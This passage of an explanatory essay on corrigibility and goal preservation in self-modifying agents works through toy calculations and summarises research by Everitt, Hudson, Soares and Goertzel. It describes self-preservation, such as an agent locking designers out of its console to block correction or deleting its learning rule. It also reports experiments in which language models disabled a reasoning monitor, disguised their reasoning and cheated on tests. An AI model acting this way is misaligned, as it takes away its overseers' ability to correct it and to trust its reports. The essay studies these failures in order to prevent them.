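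The first assumption matters most for goal preservation. If only the final agent counts, the search does not penalise anything that earlier versions do. This assumption is reasonable when the program can reset its test environment after each trial. It would be a poor one for an agent that modifies itself while working for real users, because an early version might delete somebody's files before a later version becomes reliable.

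This difference matters more as such programs come into use. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems.

### When the search changes its own rules

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two newer programs, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. It reports that this has led to improvements in several domains.

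The term "self-improvement" can refer to changes in three parts of the procedure, and the effect on the goal depends on which part the program can change. If it rewrites only its source of proposals, it may reach different policies, but the evaluator still scores them by the same standard. A bad rewrite might leave the search stuck. If the program can rewrite the acceptance rule, it may accept changes that the original rule would have rejected. If it can rewrite the evaluator, its target may change, as with the parts counter.

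*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes open-ended self-improvement through shared experience. When code passes only from parent to child, a harmful change stays within one clade. If agents also share what they have learned, a harmful lesson could spread to other clades, and the archive would offer less protection.

Self-rewarding language models judge their own answers and then train on those judgements, so the evaluator changes at every step. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove error bounds for this process in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* and show that the success of a single update depends critically on the quality of the initial model. A model with poor judgement will reward poor answers. For example, if a model slightly overrates long answers, training may make its answers longer and its preference for length stronger. Its own scores would then rise even if the answers became less useful,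 and only an evaluator outside the loop could detect the decline.

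## Can these models describe a goal that is meant to change?

A realistic agent scores the future by its present utility function and predicts its successors' choices, so it protects that function even if it is the wrong one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of their positive theorem. If the designers specify the function wrongly and later try to change it, the agent will resist.

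Consider a workshop machine whose utility function gives 1 for each finished part, because its designers forgot that parts can crack. When it works fast, it makes 0.8 parts per step on average, but only a quarter of them are sound. When it works carefully, it makes 0.5 parts per step, all of them sound. The designers now offer a corrected function that gives 1 for each sound part. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two ways of working have these values:

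| | By the original function | By the corrected function |
|---|---|---|
| Always work fast | 8 | 2 |
| Always work carefully | 5 | 5 |

If the machine accepts the correction while it is working fast, its successor will work carefully from the next step on. Under the original function, accepting is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.3 and refusing is worth 8. A machine that cannot refuse may still be able to spend a step locking the designers out of its console before the correction arrives. Under the original function, this is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is more than 5.3, so the machine locks them out. Under the corrected function, accepting is worth 4.7 and locking the console only 1.8.

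Even conclusive evidence that its designers made a mistake wouldn't affect the machine's choice, because its function scores parts and not the designers' intentions.

### Learning a goal from feedback

Designers could instead let the agent learn its goal from evidence about what people want, an approach called value learning. Whether the agent cooperates depends on where the designers put the uncertainty.

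In one design, learning replaces the utility function. The machine starts with the original function, and after one step of feedback a learning rule installs either the original or the corrected function. The machine considers these equally likely. By its present function, keeping the rule is worth

0.8 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5) = 6.65,

and deleting it is worth 8. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent of this type will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

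In the other design, the utility function stays fixed but refers to something the machine doesn't know. It gives 1 for each part of the kind the designers want, and the machine thinks it equally likely that they want any part or only sound ones. Working fast for ever is then worth 5 on average, and so is working carefully for ever. Working fast for one step and then following the designers' feedback is worth

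0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5) = 6.35.

This machine has a reason to keep listening to feedback. Its behaviour changes as it learns, but its utility function doesn't, so the ordinary theorems apply to it. They also imply that the machine will preserve any error in the rule it uses to interpret feedback. If the rule makes it certain that the designers want any part at all, further feedback is worthless to it.

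*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) relies on the same idea. According to Hudson's summary in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), an AI that tries to maximise a person's utility, but is unsure what that utility is, will accept a shutdown request because the request is evidence that shutting down is best. Hudson adds that this may not hold when information is partial, and that getting an AI to aim at a person's utility in the first place is a difficult open problem.

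### Paying the agent to accept a correction

Designers who can't rely on the agent's uncertainty might add a bonus to its reward for accepting corrections. In the workshop, accepting lowers the machine's expected reward under its original function from 8 to 5.3, so a bonus below 2.7 is too small. A larger bonus makes corrections valuable to the machine in themselves. With a bonus of 4, an accepted correction is worth 9.3. If the designers weren't planning to send one, the machine would waste a step provoking them, because that is worth 0.9 × 9.3 = 8.4 and working undisturbed is worth only 8.

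Compensation of exactly 2.7 makes the machine indifferent. But the right amount changes with the circumstances, and too much or too little brings back one of the two motives. Even exact compensation gives the machine no reason to keep the console working, so it would let the console fail rather than accept any loss to maintain it.

The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares and colleagues, lists what designers would want instead. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, and it should neither prevent nor cause the press. Any agents it builds should behave the same way, and it should otherwise pursue its goal well. The paper also shows that it is difficult to write a utility function that meets all these requirements.

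Hudson reviews several later attempts. Koen Holtman proposed a term that cancels the expected effect of a goal update, much like the payment in 2.7. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a policy that pursues the original goal until it receives a signal to stop. According to Hudson, their method works only if the model of the world leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals, and Holtman's has a similar problem. Elliott Thornley proposed that agents compare only futures of equal length, so that they gain nothing by prolonging their own operation. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance, and that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain.

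### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's own method turns almost any goal into one that accepts updates, with no need to calculate compensation. A "goal" here is a reward function, which plays the part of the utility function, together with a discount factor. The construction has three steps:

1. Give the agent the ability to refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways.
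2. Set the discount factor to 0, and reward each action at once with the long-run value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates.
3. Add a small bonus, δ, whenever the agent chooses to accept updates.

For an ordinary action a in state s, the new reward is therefore

reward for a while refusing = Q(s, a, refuse)

reward for a while accepting = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ,

where Q is the value under the original goal. With δ = 0.1 and a correction on its way, the workshop machine compares these options:

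| Action | Value by the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work fast, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Lock the console, refuse | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Lock the console, accept | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Work fast, accept | 5.3 | 8.1 |

The machine now works fast and accepts the correction. It has no reason to provoke one, because it receives the bonus for being willing to accept a correction, whether or not one arrives. The size of δ doesn't matter in theory, since the bonus is the same for every ordinary action.

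This design deliberately uses the ignorant agent's fault, which is to plan as if nothing will change its policy. Hudson's agent plans this way only for updates that arrive through channels the designers have chosen. It correctly predicts the effects of other changes and still guards against them.

### What "corrigible" means formally

Hudson's definition compares the real world with imaginary ones where, in some future states, updates sent through the designated channels don't change the agent's goal. A goal is *corrigible* if the same actions are optimal in the real world and in every such imaginary world. The workshop's original function fails this test because accepting an update would be as good as refusing it if updates had no effect, but only refusing is optimal in the real world.

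An update may also interrupt an action and so change what happens in the world. A goal is *interruptible* if it is corrigible and the possibility of interruption also never changes which actions are optimal. The forum post *Defining corrigible and useful goals* gives an extreme example: people could stop a corrigible paperclip maximiser partway through a takeover by saying "please stop". A goal is *recursively corrigible* if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to build also have recursively corrigible goals.

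Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and interruptible whenever the original goal is "basic", meaning that it places no value on which goal the agent holds. The agent also performs as well as the original one until the first update request if a second condition holds, namely that two agents taking the same action in the same surroundings cause the same outcomes, whatever their goals. Like modification independence, this condition fails if people treat an agent differently after reading its code, though Hudson expects such differences to favour corrigible agents.

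Under the second condition, no other corrigible goal leads to better performance, as measured by the original goal, when updates have no effect. Another theorem is that if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, every interruptible goal must reward the choice of an action rather than its actual consequences. The transformed goal does this by giving the agent its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out. An agent that has mistakenly learned to value the reward signal itself therefore gains nothing by tampering with it, because the tampering would come after the reward.

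The proofs mostly follow from the definitions, which leave some gaps. Suppose the machine could strip its console for spare parts, which would raise the value of its original goal from 8 to 8.2. The transformed machine would strip the console while still agreeing to accept corrections, though none could arrive. This doesn't violate the definition, because the machine would do the same if updates had no effect. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block shutdown as a side effect, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channels always carries some penalty for the agent.

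Interruptions can also do harm. The transformed machine will start a job that is dangerous to leave half-finished even if it knows a shutdown is coming, because its reward is calculated as if it will refuse to shut down. Designers can prevent this only by making the original goal penalise states where an interruption would be dangerous.

The basic transformation doesn't protect corrigibility either. Its reward is calculated as if the machine will keep pursuing the original goal, so the machine loses nothing by turning into an agent that has that goal and refuses corrections. It would gain if the new agent were also faster. Hudson's recursive version therefore lets the agent refuse updates to any agents it builds, and subtracts a penalty for building agents that are not recursively corrigible. The penalty must exceed any possible difference in value, so anything above 10 is enough in the workshop,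 where values lie between 0 and 10. But the method requires a known list of the actions that build such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition of these actions to later work, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm could determine for every program whether it behaves incorrigibly.

### Three experiments

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles on a grid to reach its goal. Each tile shut the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent had first pushed a button to disable that tile. Only one tile was a designated shutdown channel. The transformed agent accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, about as often as the signal occurred. Each of the four alternatives did so in at most 9.4% of runs. One of them could not refuse shutdown, but in 62.5% of runs it pushed the button that disabled the designated tile.

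Another alternative agent received 128 points for accepting a shutdown and 32 for reaching the goal. An optimal agent with those rewards would readily accept, but this one accepted in only 9.4% of runs. All the agents had first practised on examples in which they refused shutdowns, so the comparison partly measures how easily each agent learned new behaviour, not only what its rewards encouraged.

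The second experiment used a grid of ripe and unripe fruit. Picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made the agent collect only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted an update in 95% to 98% of tests, depending on how much fruit there was. An agent with a large bonus for updates did so in 74% to 96% of tests, and a standard agent did so in about 5%.

Hudson also tested three language models on 64 programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read the models' reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. A prompt that described the transformed goal reduced this to 1.0%. The models' attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17.3% to 0.1%, but they cheated about as often as before.

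These falls are large, but the prompt accounts for much of them. It told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", and it dropped the earlier instruction to avoid getting caught. The results show that the models could follow a description of the transformed goal. Hudson suggests next testing whether a model trained on that goal would behave the same way, which these results don't establish.

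### Does an agent need a fixed goal?

All these methods start from an agent with a definite goal that it would otherwise protect. The forum post *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* questions that starting point. Much writing on AI risk assumes a strict hierarchy, in which a goal directs all of the system's abilities and nothing the system learns can change that goal. The post objects that humans became far more capable than other apes without such a hierarchy, and that human goals often change.

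Defenders of the assumption reply that changing goals are wasteful, so an agent that has them will want to adopt a fixed one. Suppose a machine in the workshop has a function that gives 1 for each blue part during the day and 1 for each red part at night, and each day and each night lasts one step. The machine spends half of every step changing its tools, so it makes only 0.4 parts per step of the colour that currently counts. If it instead installed a function that gives 1 for each part of either colour, it would use a general tool that makes 0.45 blue and 0.45 red parts per step. Alternatively, during the day it could install the blue function permanently and make 0.8 blue parts per step.

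| What the machine does from the next step on | Value by the day function |
|---|---|
| Keeps alternating | 2.1 |
| Follows the compromise | 4.45 |
| Makes blue parts for ever | 7.6 |

The night function ranks its own options in the same way. Both functions therefore rank the compromise above alternating, which is the reply's main point, but each ranks its own takeover higher still. In Everitt and colleagues' model, a modification always succeeds, so the machine will remove the inactive function at the first chance. The compromise becomes attractive only if a takeover is likely to fail. If a failed attempt leaves the machine alternating as before, the day function ranks attempting a takeover above the compromise whenever the chance of success is above about 43%. Even if the reply is right that the goal will become fixed, the designers may get whichever goal was active when the machine learned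 to modify itself.

The reply also assumes that the machine is already coherent at each moment, with a function that scores the whole future. With a discount factor of 0, as in Hudson's construction, the daytime machine would score only the present step, so it would value all three options at 0.4 and have no reason to fix its goal. The argument therefore explains how far-sighted optimisers might resolve a conflict, but not why a system with looser, situation-dependent goals would become a far-sighted optimiser.

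The machine must also be able to change its goal and know how to do it. This weakens the comparison with humans, who cannot simply edit what they value. Human history shows that changing goals are compatible with great ability, but not that people would leave their goals open to change if they could make them permanent. The forum text *Why corrigibility matters if it matters at all* argues that resistance is not a practical problem because rationality "never goes all the way down". Simple lower-level processes shape the values of toddlers and some animals without any need to persuade them first, and something similar might work for AI. That seems right for a system that can't reach those processes, but if it can rewrite them, its present goal gives it a reason to control them.

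### Goals that converge or change slowly

A different approach is to give the agent a goal about how its goals may change, which Goertzel (2024) calls a "metagoal" in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. Goertzel doubts that designers can keep part of a highly capable system unchangeable, because the flexible parts will get around the fixed ones and the system may persuade or bribe others to alter them. Metagoals are meant to make goal stability, or slow change, more likely without guaranteeing it.

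The goal-stability metagoal requires each change of goal to be smaller than the one before by a fixed factor:

distance from present goal to next goal < c × distance from previous goal to present goal, where c < 1.

The idea comes from the contraction mapping theorem. A contraction is a rule F that shrinks the distance between any two points to at most c times what it was, for some fixed c below 1. By this theorem, a contraction on a complete space, such as the number line, has exactly one fixed point, where F(x) = x, and applying F repeatedly from any starting point converges to it.

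For example, let x be the weight from 0 to 10 that the machine gives to making sound parts, and let every revision replace x with

F(x) = 0.5x + 3.

| Revisions | Starting from 0 | Starting from 10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 6.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 6.25 | 0.625 |

Both machines approach 6, the only number for which F(x) = x.

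Goertzel's metagoal is weaker than the theorem's condition because it compares successive changes in one machine rather than two machines with different starting points. One machine might start with a weight of 0 and raise it by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, approaching 2. Another might start at 10 and lower its weight by the same amounts, approaching 8. Both satisfy the metagoal with c = 0.6, but their weights don't converge to the same value. The metagoal also sets no limit on the first change, and later changes can add to it. With c = 0.9, the goal could end up almost ten times as far from the original as it was after the first change.

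Goertzel applies the theorem to probability distributions over the system's states, and expects random disturbances to keep the goals changing slightly forever. Here the metagoal reduces the size of each change but doesn't pull the goal back to where it began. A machine that shifted its weight by 0.01 in the same direction at every revision would move it from 0 to 5 in 500 revisions. The drift is bounded only if the whole system behaves like a contraction on average, and the metagoal alone does not ensure this.

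The metagoal for "moderated goal evolution" allows continued change but limits its pace. One version uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a continuous rule from a compact, convex set to itself has at least one fixed point, but not that repeating the rule will reach one. On the numbers from 0 to 10, the rule F(x) = 10 − x has a fixed point at 5, but a machine that starts at 2 alternates between 8 and 2 and never reaches it. Goertzel relies on the system to search intelligently for changes that bring it close to a fixed point, perhaps by simulating variants of itself. This would require a great deal of computing power, and the system would have to remain simple enough to predict its own behaviour.

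Goertzel acknowledges that the paper only sketches its proofs, and lists seven ways the argument for contraction might fail. For example, the metagoal might have too little influence, rare events might cause large changes, or later self-modifications might erode the metagoal. The measure of distance might also leave out something important. If it left out whether parts were sound, cracks could stop mattering to the machine's goal without the goal appearing to change.

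The metagoal must also be protected from modification. Most changes of goal are losses by the machine's present utility function, so a realistic agent that judged only by that function would remove a metagoal that required such changes. Designers could build the metagoal into the utility function, but the function would then score the agent's own stored goals. This would violate modification independence, so Theorem 16 would no longer apply. Goertzel also considers letting the metagoal and the distance measure change, as long as their changes also shrink. The analysis then relies on a fixed distance measure outside the system, and the paper assumes without proof that changes that shrink by the system's own measure also shrink by the fixed one.

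Goertzel's preferred design is a hybrid that allows faster change when the system has failed to satisfy its goals for a long time. This could help a machine whose original task had become impossible. It would also let the machine escape a difficult goal by adopting an easier one, which is how the hedonistic agent fails.
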